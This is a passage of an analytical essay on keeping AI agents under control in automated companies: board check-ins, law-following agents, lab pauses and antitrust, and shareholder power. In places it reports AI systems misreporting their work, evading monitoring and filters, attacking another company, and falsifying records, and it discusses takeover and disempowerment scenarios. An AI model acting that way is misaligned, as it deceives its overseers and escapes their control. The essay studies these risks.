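The logistics company would face the same trade-off. Suppose the board has banned unsafe carriers, and on a busy Friday every approved carrier is full. An agent that stops to ask leaves the freight in the warehouse, while one that doesn't might book a banned carrier through a broker and report only that the delivery went out on time. Agents that stayed within their authority in 99.9 per cent of decisions would still exceed it 100 times a day. If they asked permission in just 1 per cent of cases, the chief executive would get 1,000 requests a day, the most she could judge even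 on a generous assumption.

OpenAI stuck to its decision to shelve the model. It gave up the October launch and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before using the successor more widely in its own work, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. A similar system would give the logistics board the narrower kind of stop it needs.

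OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the successor performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and some tests suggested it was better at evading monitoring. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating the omissions.

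The shelving shows that people at a leading laboratory can still refuse to put a model to work, even one they had planned to sell within weeks. Refusing was fairly easy, though, because customers could keep using the older model and nobody had yet given the new one a business to run. Once a model does all of a company's work, shelving it means shutting the company or having other agents ready.

### Should agents refuse unlawful orders?

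Human employees sometimes refuse illegal orders, and one proposal would have AI agents do the same. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in high-stakes settings, AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal but break the law when the expected benefit to their employer outweighs the likely penalty. A henchman might report the company's taxes correctly because the authorities check them, but falsify inspection records that nobody is likely to check. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to want henchmen, so they doubt that the market alone will supply law-abiding agents.

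Current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, so O'Keefe and colleagues don't want programmers to translate every statute into code. Future agents could look up the rules and consult lawyers in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the core parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law (the law of compensation for harm). They don't require perfect obedience to every law, and are open to letting an agent take some legal risks.

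One obstacle to making AI agents follow the law is that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't one, so strictly speaking it can't break the law. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) says that telling AIs to follow the law is at present a bit like telling cows to. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that legislators give AI agents duties without giving them rights. Fines and lawsuits could deter people from using agents that would break the law for them, and for the most sensitive work, anyone deploying an agent might first have to show that it follows the law.

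They think the case for requiring law-following agents is strongest in government, because officials who break the law often have immunity from lawsuits. They are unsure when the law should require such agents elsewhere, so they do not claim that a logistics company must use them. The altered inspection records are still a good reason to require them there, because a law-following agent would refuse the chief executive's order to alter the records and would refuse the same order from the board.

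The dismissal is a harder test because the agents should obey the lawful chief executive and may not know who that is. The directors say they have removed her, but she says their meeting was invalid. Wu and his opponents also both claimed to have the law on their side. Delaware's corporation statute lets a director or shareholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds an office, and the court often restricts the company to ordinary business while the case is pending. Agents could follow a similar rule, continuing deliveries but refusing large or irreversible orders from either side until the court decides. But a dismissed executive could then delay the board just by disputing the vote.

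That delay is part of a broader objection that an agent able to refuse unlawful orders can veto its owners' decisions. It may misread a statute, or someone may give it false facts. If all 10,000 agents run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake. A human company whose lawyer wrongly objects to a contract can ask another lawyer, but the logistics board could find its whole staff refusing a lawful order.

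The board's control depends largely on what an agent does after it refuses an order. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, allows Claude to decline a task as a conscientious objector but not to use deception or sabotage to resist legitimate oversight. If agents followed this rule, the board could still get human legal advice, have people do the task or replace the agents. The refusal would cause delay and expense, but the board would keep control of the company.

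An agent that only refuses to alter the inspection records also does less than a human whistleblower, because it has not told the police about the death. If it reported its suspicions to outsiders, it might expose a real crime, but a competitor might equally trick it into leaking confidential records.

A board's power to replace agents that wrongly refuse orders also lets it replace agents that are right to refuse. The chief executive who wants the records altered can look for an AI henchman from another supplier, or run one on rented computers. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore also consider technical measures to keep AI henchmen from using large-scale computing infrastructure.

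## Does competition push boards to give up control?

A board might order its AI agents to stop asking for approval, because checks take time and a rival without them could win its customers. Agents that obey every order would obey this one too. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes how humans could lose control of a whole economy this way, even though no AI system seizes power and no company intends to exclude people.

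### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote his argument as a story. It goes roughly like this:

1. Technology companies develop software that reads a business's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them.
2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
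3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. They supply materials, land, construction and power, and some have robots that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers at these companies have retired on generous terms.
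5. Goods become very cheap. The companies seem to be maximising production, but their real objectives are whatever their early training rewarded, and nobody can read those. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy.
6. People eventually agree that the companies' objectives threaten them. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, and humanity dies out.

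Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Likewise, fixing or closing one company would change little if competition put another in its place.

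The story is a thought experiment, and its later steps are far more speculative than its early ones. Businesses often fall behind competitors when they refuse useful software, but the idea that companies could defend their factories against every government is much harder to believe.

### The order to stop checking in

In the discussion below his post, Critch described how boards give up control. At first the directors meet regularly with the AI chief executive and correct its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them more often. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

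Suppose the hypothetical logistics company has one rival, and each earns $10 million a year while both boards keep their checks. A company that drops its checks alone takes $4 million of profit from the slower one. Its agents' uncorrected mistakes cost it $2 million. The logistics company would then earn:

| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics board keeps its checks | $10 million | $6 million |
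| Logistics board drops its checks | $12 million | $8 million |

The company earns $2 million more if its board drops the checks, whatever the rival does. The rival's board faces the same choice, so both boards drop the checks, and each company earns $8 million instead of the $10 million it would have earned if both had kept them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma disappears if the mistakes cost a company more than $4 million, because then each board would keep its checks even if the other didn't. Competition therefore threatens checks mainly where mistakes cost the company less than speed earns it, and this can happen even when the mistakes do terrible harm to other people. If an unsafe carrier's truck kills another driver, most of the loss falls on the driver's family, and the table doesn't include that loss.

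### Would an aligned company let this happen?

AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy thought the story blamed competition for problems caused by bad AI. Kosoy pointed out that the management software wasn't pursuing its owners' goals, which is ordinary misalignment.

Christiano asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were trying to benefit its shareholders. An aligned company would automate, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as any other, then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI systems would put as much effort into securing them as the companies in the story put into building factories.

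Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. The AI chief executive in his scenario keeps the board satisfied with each decision, given what competitors are doing, but it isn't perfectly aligned. As the check-ins lapse, its decisions move further from what the directors would want if they had time to think.

Christiano also wondered why the AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. According to Critch, the AI has already warned the directors that going faster has a downside, and they have overruled it. After that, it seldom consults them.

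That reply explains why the directors don't hear about each contract, but not why they would hear nothing about a catastrophe, so Christiano has the better argument on this point. A monthly warning would hardly slow an AI system down. A system that took an order to stop asking permission as an order to keep quiet about danger would also be badly misreading its owners.

But a warning may not be enough. If the logistics board responds by restoring the checks, the company earns $6 million instead of $8 million, while its rival carries on as before. The board needs a deal with its rival, and Kosoy suggested that people with aligned AI could ask the AI to work out how to cooperate. The AI chief executives could then propose to one another that all their companies restore the checks.

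Critch was less hopeful, because he thought companies would find it easier to make deals about simple goals, such as producing more, than about complicated ones, such as protecting what people value. The parts of each company that pursue production might then cooperate so well that they overwhelmed everyone else. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American widget company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition would eliminate companies that did this. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But ordinary companies make such deals all the time and still pay their shareholders, so the example doesn't show how the owners would lose control.

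The two men also disagreed about what to call the problem. Christiano called an AI system that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want "a paradigm example of being misaligned". Critch saw the problem as a failure of bargaining between boards. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that the story would be much less plausible if either failure were missing, and Critch agreed. Dropping the checks would do little harm if AI systems went on serving their owners without supervision, and boards would have a better chance of catching an imperfect system early if they could all keep their checks.

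They still disagreed about which failure more researchers should work on and how likely the bad outcome was. Critch personally judged that there was at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He said his estimate had fallen over the previous three years.

### How small errors add up

Critch thought it unsafe to treat a nearly aligned system as an aligned one, because small shortfalls can compound. Although 0.9999 is close to 1, multiplying it by itself a million times gives practically zero.

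The multiplication applies only when each step builds on the one before, so the logistics company wouldn't go astray in ten days just because its agents make a million decisions in that time. If the decisions are separate and 99.99 per cent of them are right, the agents make about 100 mistakes in a million, which may be fewer than human staff would make.

Errors can compound when AI systems train or instruct other AI systems. Suppose a company replaces its agents every month, and each generation passes on 99 per cent of what the owners intended. After a year, 0.99¹², or about 89 per cent, is left. After ten years, 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30 per cent, is left. But if the directors review the new agents once a year and restore the original intentions, the figure never falls below about 89 per cent.

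Nobody can really measure what percentage of an intention survives, and some errors would cancel out. The example still shows why a board should worry more about losing its check-ins than about any single mistake. It also suggests that rare checks could be enough if the directors can recognise what has been lost from their original intention. That is difficult if they rely on the agents' own reports.

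An AI system whose goal was to serve its owners might also look for these errors and fix them, which would make even the annual review less important. Critch doubted that a system could start very far from perfect and still correct itself in this way. The answer probably depends on how the system was imperfect. One that had misunderstood an instruction might readily accept a correction, but one that had learned to value production for its own sake might not treat that as an error.

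### How much does oversight cost?

Christiano mainly argued that preserving human values takes so few resources that competition could hardly erode them, unless alignment itself turns out to be hard. He based this partly on savings rates, which are relevant to what shareholders own rather than to what boards check. Critch agreed that supporting humans takes very few resources in the long run, but he worried that companies that pursue only growth might pull ahead quickly in the early years of a race.

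Suppose a company grows by 20 per cent a year with human checks, and a rival of the same size grows faster without them.

| Rival's yearly growth | Company's size relative to its rival after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| 30% | 92% | 67% | 45% |
| 50% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 100% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

If both companies grow by reinvesting their profits, the checks use up about 9 per cent of profit in the first row and 80 per cent in the last. In the first row, which fits Christiano's view, the company with the checks would take about 42 years to fall to half its rival's size, so its directors would have plenty of time to notice and respond. In the last row, it would take 16 months.

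The careful company also becomes about six times larger over the ten years in every row. Its shareholders might not mind owning a business 0.6 per cent of its rival's size, but relative size matters if the rival can take its customers, outbid it for warehouses or buy it.

How easily a rival can take customers depends on the market. Suppose checks add 1 per cent to the logistics company's costs. Customers who trust the company and dislike switching may pay the extra 1 per cent. But if their own AI agents always accept the cheapest quote, the company would lose almost every order by charging 1 per cent more. It would have to match the rival's price and absorb the cost. A company that kept 5 per cent of its revenue as profit could do that and still keep about 4 per cent, but one that kept 0.5 per cent would lose money. So the pressure to drop checks would be strongest in markets with thin profits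 and automated buyers, even if the checks were cheap.

A board can also have humans check only some decisions. If the logistics company held 1 per cent of its decisions for human approval, and half of those deals fell through during the wait, it would lose 0.5 per cent of its deals. Holding every decision would be ruinous. The company could instead review a random sample the next day, which would delay no deals but would come too late to prevent a bad one.

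One participant in the discussion suspected that Critch and Christiano had different kinds of checks in mind. If a small team can check an AI chief executive in a couple of days, the system was probably close to what its owners wanted, and a company that skips the check is giving in to competition. If a proper check takes a large fraction of the effort of training the system, Christiano's explanation, misalignment, fits better. Nobody has measured how much effort a check would take at a fully automated firm.

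### Why the cost might rise

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a similar account, which it calls the erosion of control. Under pressure from competitors, managers hand over authority in small steps that each save time or money.

Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on dependence than Critch does. They argue that once AI systems set the pace of business, people need more AI just to keep up. Workers lose the skills they would need to take over again, and essential services rely so heavily on AI that switching it off would threaten people's livelihoods. They compare this to a power grid, which a country can't turn off without enormous harm.

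If they are right, companies won't stay at one row of the table, because human oversight causes a greater relative delay as the work gets faster. Suppose a human approval takes one hour. That adds 0.4 per cent to a contract negotiation that takes companies ten days, but it is six times as long as a negotiation that their agents finish in ten minutes. If a board dropped its checks, lost skills would make the decision hard to reverse. After two years, the board might find nobody who still knew how to do them.

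But this is a short passage in a paper about national security, and it has no data on how fast any of this happens. Physical work would slow the process. AI agents can agree in seconds to move a load from Chicago to Denver, but the truck still needs most of a day to get there, and a person could review the booking while it is on the road. AI auditors might also lower the cost of oversight as faster business raises it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a real pressure but don't show that it outweighs these opposing ones in every industry.

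### What the AI laboratories did in 2026

The AI laboratories are not fully automated, but their executives already have to choose between careful checks and speed, with rivals close behind.

Anthropic's behaviour in February 2026 looks much like Critch's story. The company had unilaterally pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but keeping that pledge might have meant falling behind. It dropped the pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported that Anthropic eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

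The summer's events suggest that competition does not push boards to give up control. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, and work on its next Astra model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, says that the pause covered training meant for deployment and lasted two weeks, and that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training of its most capable models.

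So a leading company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. These pauses were fairly small sacrifices, though. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, and OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The August pause also followed an attack that the whole industry knew about, when carrying on as usual could have damaged OpenAI's reputation. Anthropic's old pledge was a bigger sacrifice because it had no time limit. The laboratories seem willing to accept short delays after an accident, but Anthropic dropped the only open-ended commitment among these cases under competitive pressure.

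On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking the industry to slow down, not stop. His first step was to give independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of continuing access to a laboratory that its employees have. The next steps were coordination between companies and then between countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

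Critch expected boards to feel roughly this way. Each company could have slowed down alone for as long as it liked, but the companies' leaders wanted to slow down together.

One weakness of any such deal is that each company needs to know whether the others are keeping their word. Hendrycks and colleagues expect voluntary pauses between countries to fail partly because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Evaluators could reduce the same suspicion between companies, but only about companies that let them in.

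Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to Amodei's call without endorsing it. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive works best when the customer is the one in danger. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which hadn't chosen to use them, just as drivers on the road don't choose the logistics company's carriers.

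Some critics doubt that safety is the real motive. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext to build a cartel. John Bergmayer, legal director at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that companies sometimes seek regulation to slow their own growth, and sometimes out of caution before a stock market listing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to list their shares. Companies can have these motives and still be sincerely worried, and an agreement to slow down could help established laboratories as well as make them safer.

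### What antitrust law does to agreements between boards

If the boards of several freight companies agreed that a person must approve every large contract, they could escape the prisoner's dilemma, but they might also break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A customer could similarly accuse the freight companies of conspiring to offer slower service.

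Companies that agree with each other to keep checks may break antitrust law even if they mean well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is bad. The case for agreed checks in Critch's story is close to that argument.

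Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and support competition. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which can allow a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project. Bergmayer thinks the laboratories chose their words badly. In his view, they could have presented their plan as joint work on safety protocols, with the delay as a side effect. Instead they called for a slowdown, which is the kind of language antitrust economists look for first.

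The freight companies could follow the same advice. A shared standard for testing AI agents would be easier to defend than a rule delaying every contract by an hour, even if the tests delayed business just as much.

European regulators have punished cooperation that limited safety or quality. Clubic reports that carmakers who had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems also agreed not to clean emissions beyond what the law required, and paid about $1 billion in fines. Boards that agreed to keep human checks would have a better defence, because they would be promising to do more than the law required, but they would still be promising not to compete on speed.

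The laboratories disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust waiver to work together. Amodei asked for one so that they could discuss joint limits on pace, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without a waiver. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that the three companies had been talking for weeks and were planning an industry standards body. Both may be right, because sharing test methods carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing when to release the next model.

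*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to organise the safety talks. An exemption written by the largest companies could keep out smaller ones. But without any protection, a cautious board may decide that talking to its rivals is too dangerous, even about checks that all of them want.

That fear is reasonable. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, someone had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), claiming that they illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this could have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit isn't proof of an agreement, and companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. But a plaintiff who wins an antitrust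 case in the United States can collect three times the damage, so even a weak claim can make directors nervous.

Companies also have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel* (2026), a newsletter article, explains that federal agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. One submission proposed protecting research partnerships whose members together have less than 25 per cent of the market. That would help small companies, but a partnership of the leading laboratories would almost certainly exceed the limit. Holland & Knight considers the National Cooperative Research and Production Act only partial protection for joint research. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing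 law was clear enough.

Critch's story also includes a problem with antitrust law. Courts judge antitrust cases largely by what happens to consumers, so it is hard to win a case against companies that flood the market with cheap goods. The same standard makes judges suspicious of boards that agree to go more slowly, because slower companies usually produce less or charge more. Under this standard, judges can't easily count the benefit of keeping people in control, which has no price and may not appear for years.

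A freight company's board can still adopt its own checks, publish them and hope that other companies do the same. It can also ask a legislature to require them of everyone, since American law generally protects companies that petition the government together. It takes a much greater legal risk if it asks its rivals to promise to adopt the same checks.

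## Do shareholders keep control over what their companies do?

If the logistics company's board drops its checks to keep up with a rival, the shareholders can elect another board. They are also entitled to their portion of whatever the directors pay out, and they can sell their shares. People who expect owners to benefit from full automation mostly argue about the income, but control depends much more on the votes.

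### Income, votes and the power to sell

Suppose the company has 10 million shares worth $20 each, and a retired nurse owns 1,000 of them. The company earns $10 million a year, so her part of the profit is $1,000. She has one of every 10,000 votes. She has read that the company uses unsafe carriers and wants it to stop.

She can spend her income on other things, such as a donation to a road-safety charity, but that doesn't change which trucks the company hires. Her votes help choose the directors, but most shareholder proposals at American companies are only requests to the board. If she sells her shares for $20,000, someone else owns them and the trucks keep running. Selling puts pressure on directors when many owners do it at once, because a low share price makes it easier for another investor to buy a majority and replace the board. A low price also makes it harder for the company to raise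 money by issuing shares, though a company that funds itself from its profits can ignore that.

The nurse's income from her shares depends partly on shareholders' votes, because shareholders elect the directors, who decide whether to declare a dividend. If the directors always accept the AI agents' advice to reinvest the profit, she could own part of a fast-growing company for 20 years without receiving any dividends. She could still sell her shares, but the buyer would be paying for dividends that a later board might also decline to declare.

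### Owners who understand little and still get paid

Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that shareholders already own companies they don't understand. Most people with a pension have little idea what the companies they own are doing, and many chief executives can't follow most of what goes on below them. Yet companies don't stray very far from their shareholders' interests, and shares have been among the best investments available. On this view, full automation would naturally lead to AI-run companies that pass most of their surplus to their owners, who could spend it however they liked. The critics ask what else would have to go wrong for all owners to lose out.

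This is a strong argument about income. But the nurse can get by knowing so little partly because other people watch companies for her. Analysts read the accounts, and activist investors buy large stakes to press for changes. Barclays figures in *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) show that activists won 45 board seats in the first quarter of the year, 41 of them through settlements. By 1 June only one contest for board seats had gone to a vote at a company worth $250 million or more, and the challenger won it. Directors often give way to an owner who has money at stake and has studied the company.

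Fully automated firms would need such investors too. If nobody outside the company could tell a good decision from a bad one, the nurse couldn't rely on anyone else to monitor it. AI analysts might inform activists better than they are informed now, as long as the analysts can get evidence that the company's own agents didn't write.

### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge compares today's owners of capital with the aristocrats who owned most of the land when the Industrial Revolution began. The aristocrats had nearly all the capital and controlled the government, but within 100 to 200 years they were at best a minor force. Millidge thinks human owners could lose their position just as peacefully.

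Millidge first points to a change in which kind of capital mattered. Factories and railways replaced farmland, and people who had begun with one small factory or mine overtook the landowners by reinvesting their profits. Full automation could similarly favour computing power, AI systems or things nobody owns yet. An index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, doesn't give investors a piece of everything, because those lists contain established companies. Millidge expects the fastest growth in new companies, which often need little outside money.

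The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that private companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Small investors can't easily buy into those companies. They also can't easily judge what the companies are worth, since much of the value lies in secret technology.

Trammell and Patel nevertheless expect the existing rich to keep their wealth. In the past, new fortunes went to founders, and landowners could not own the founders. An AI system that founds companies is capital, so its owner can keep it and leave it to her children. Once AI does all the work, they argue, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who started richest, saved most and invested for the long run. This is the best reply to Millidge's history, but it depends on the law continuing to treat AI systems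 as property.

When Millidge reposted *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that people notice the families who survived and forget the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for the typical noble family. Millidge's comparison, though, is about losing a say in how the country is run, which may have happened even to nobles whose descendants stayed rich. He expects most people to live far better than they do now while their share of wealth and power shrinks.

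Millidge also argues that owners can't collect all the gains from businesses they don't understand. A landowner who rented a site to a factory owner didn't know how productive the factory would be, so he couldn't charge the site's full value, and the factory owner kept the difference. To collect all the gains from AI-run businesses, human owners would need a monopoly on capital and would have to charge each business the most it could pay.

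His last argument applies even if humans still own everything. Investors with money in hundreds of companies have little reason to study any one of them, while managers know their own company and think about it all day. AI managers would also be faster than the owners and better at coordinating with one another. Humans might therefore lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

One reader replied that well-aligned AI would remove both the leak and the problem with managers. In the reader's analogy, aristocrats who held a given percentage of capital would have had the same percentage of industrialists and workers wholly devoted to making them richer. That answers Millidge if the AI is devoted to the owners. But an agent at the logistics company might be devoted to the chief executive, who writes its standing instructions, and would then serve her against the shareholders. Shareholders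 also want different things, since the nurse wants safe carriers and her neighbour may want the largest dividend.

Millidge weakens his own case about leaks by saying that businesses have little direct incentive to build AI agents that act independently of human instructions. He thinks such agents are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. Some readers disagreed, arguing that an agent that can pursue long-term goals is worth more to an employer than one that can't. The argument about management is more convincing because it applies even without independent agents, as long as owners can't follow what their managers do.

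### How much could AI agents keep for themselves?

An agency rent is the extra pay an agent gets because its principal can't see everything it knows and does. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that these rents are usually modest. He was answering Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which people lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals such as profit. Hanson replied that the large literature on agency doesn't show that smarter agents cause worse problems. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still produce limited losses. In his example, a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage her fortune isn't obviously worse off if she hires a more capable manager.

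Hanson finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the business. If AI agents kept 10 per cent of the logistics company's $10 million profit, the owners would get $9 million. If the profit rose to $1 billion, the agents would keep $100 million and the owners would get $900 million, so the owners would benefit from the growth.

According to the same literature, agents are harder to control when they can hide information, are difficult to replace, and can easily coordinate. Ten thousand copies of one model, overseen by six people, are worrying because they may be able to hide information and coordinate easily. But software can record everything it does, and its owner can replace it with another copy. If a principal could monitor an agent perfectly, a contract could punish every lapse, and the agent would earn no rent.

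Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI?*, reply that economists have rarely modelled agents more intelligent than their principals, and that the models' results depend heavily on their assumptions. Hanson's evidence is therefore reassuring about ordinary delegation but has little bearing on agents more intelligent than their owners. Carlier and Davidson also think AI agents could accumulate wealth through agency rents. Hanson agrees that AI systems could accumulate wealth, and writes that they might eventually control most capital if they earned income and saved it.

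### How quickly could humans lose their share?

Suppose humans have 99 per cent of the world's wealth and the other 1 per cent is AI-directed capital, meaning wealth that AI systems invest for purposes no living person controls. Both earn 20 per cent a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, and humans consume a fraction *c* of their returns. Human wealth then grows by a factor of 1.2 − 0.2*c* each year, and the two sides are equal after

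*t* = ln 99 / ln[1.2 / (1.2 − 0.2*c*)] years.

| Share of returns humans consume | Yearly growth of human wealth | Years until the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25 |
| 30% | 14% | 90 |
| 1% | 19.8% | 2,750 |

In the middle row, humans would be more than 100,000 times richer by the time the AI systems caught up with them. This fits Millidge's picture of people getting richer but losing their relative position. The last row shows that people who saved nearly everything wouldn't lose their lead through consumption alone. It isn't a forecast, because no economy could grow by 20 per cent a year for that long.

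Small differences in returns matter much more. If humans consumed 1 per cent of their returns and the AI systems earned 21 per cent instead of 20, the wait would fall from 2,750 years to about 460. At 25 per cent it would be 108 years. Trammell and Patel explain that returns differ partly because large investors can pay for better advice and get into private companies. This would favour humans at first because they would have most of the money. But over the long run, wealth concentrates among investors who save patiently and choose their risks by something close to the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel apply this to rich and poor people, but it would apply equally to an AI system that never spent anything.

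The example also assumes that no wealth passes between humans and AI systems. Suppose humans begin with everything and reinvest all they keep, but AI systems retain some of the gains on human capital each year and invest them at the same 20 per cent. If AI systems retain 1 per cent of the gains, the human share of wealth falls to half after about 415 years. If they retain 10 per cent, this takes 41 years, and if they retain half, it takes 8. Millidge calls it mathematically impossible for the original owners to keep their share unless they capture every gain. He is right in the long run, but at 1 per cent the decline would take centuries. He thinks established owners have historically captured less than half of new value, which would put the world near the 8-year case if AI systems got all the rest.

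In the past, whatever owners did not receive went to other people. A 10 per cent rent is modest by Hanson's standard and would leave owners richer every year, but AI systems that could keep and reinvest it would own half of everything within a working lifetime. Hanson and Millidge can therefore both be right, he about owners' growing income and Millidge about their shrinking share of wealth.

Property rights could change these figures faster than investment does. An AI manager that stole a company's money would move that wealth from humans to AI in an afternoon. If humans consume 30 per cent, a 30 per cent tax on AI-directed returns would hold the ratio at 99 to 1 indefinitely. To keep their property, humans would also need a legal system that still enforced their claims and a government that didn't take the property itself.

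### Could the owner be an AI system?

An AI system can't own property in its own name today. When the logistics company pays for its agents, the money goes to the AI supplier and its shareholders, so any excess the agents obtained for their supplier would enrich other people. Millidge's argument depends on AI systems having the power to change this rule, as one of his readers pointed out. The memberless company and the pair of Delaware companies that own each other would get around the rule if a court or regulator allowed them.

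Trusts are a more ordinary route. Trammell and Patel expect more rich people to put their wealth into trusts that keep heirs from spending it quickly, and they note that AI systems may be able to commit to a policy more easily than people can. A billionaire could leave her shares to a trust and require the trustee to follow an AI system's decisions. After her death, her children might receive a small allowance while the system reinvested the rest under instructions that nobody alive could change. A charitable foundation could work similarly. American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year, but one that earned 20 per cent would still grow by roughly 15 per cent.

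If such a trust held most of the logistics company's shares, living people could no longer control the company through the annual vote. The directors would be human, but the trust would elect them, and no human could persuade it to vote differently.

### Who casts the votes now

Small shareholders mostly don't vote. Hunter (2026) reports in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* that individual investors vote at a rate of about 30 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for institutions such as funds. A nurse with one vote in 10,000 at a logistics company has little reason to spend an evening reading its annual statement.

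Companies have begun to automate these missing votes in their own favour. Individual investors can sign up to have their shares voted as the board recommends at every meeting, unless they choose to vote differently. The SEC's staff cleared Exxon Mobil's programme in September 2025 and Tesla's a year later, and said that any company could copy Tesla's. JPMorganChase announced one for its own shareholders on 30 November 2026. The shareholder activist James McRitchie called the design "blatantly one-sided".

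The effect could be large. Suppose individuals hold 40 per cent of the logistics company and institutions hold the rest, and both vote at the usual rates. Owners of about 58 per cent of the shares then vote, so opponents of the board need a little over 29 per cent of all shares to win. If half of the individuals who don't vote sign up, the board gains the votes of another 14 per cent of shares. Its opponents then need 36 per cent of all shares, which is 62 per cent of the votes that people still cast for themselves.

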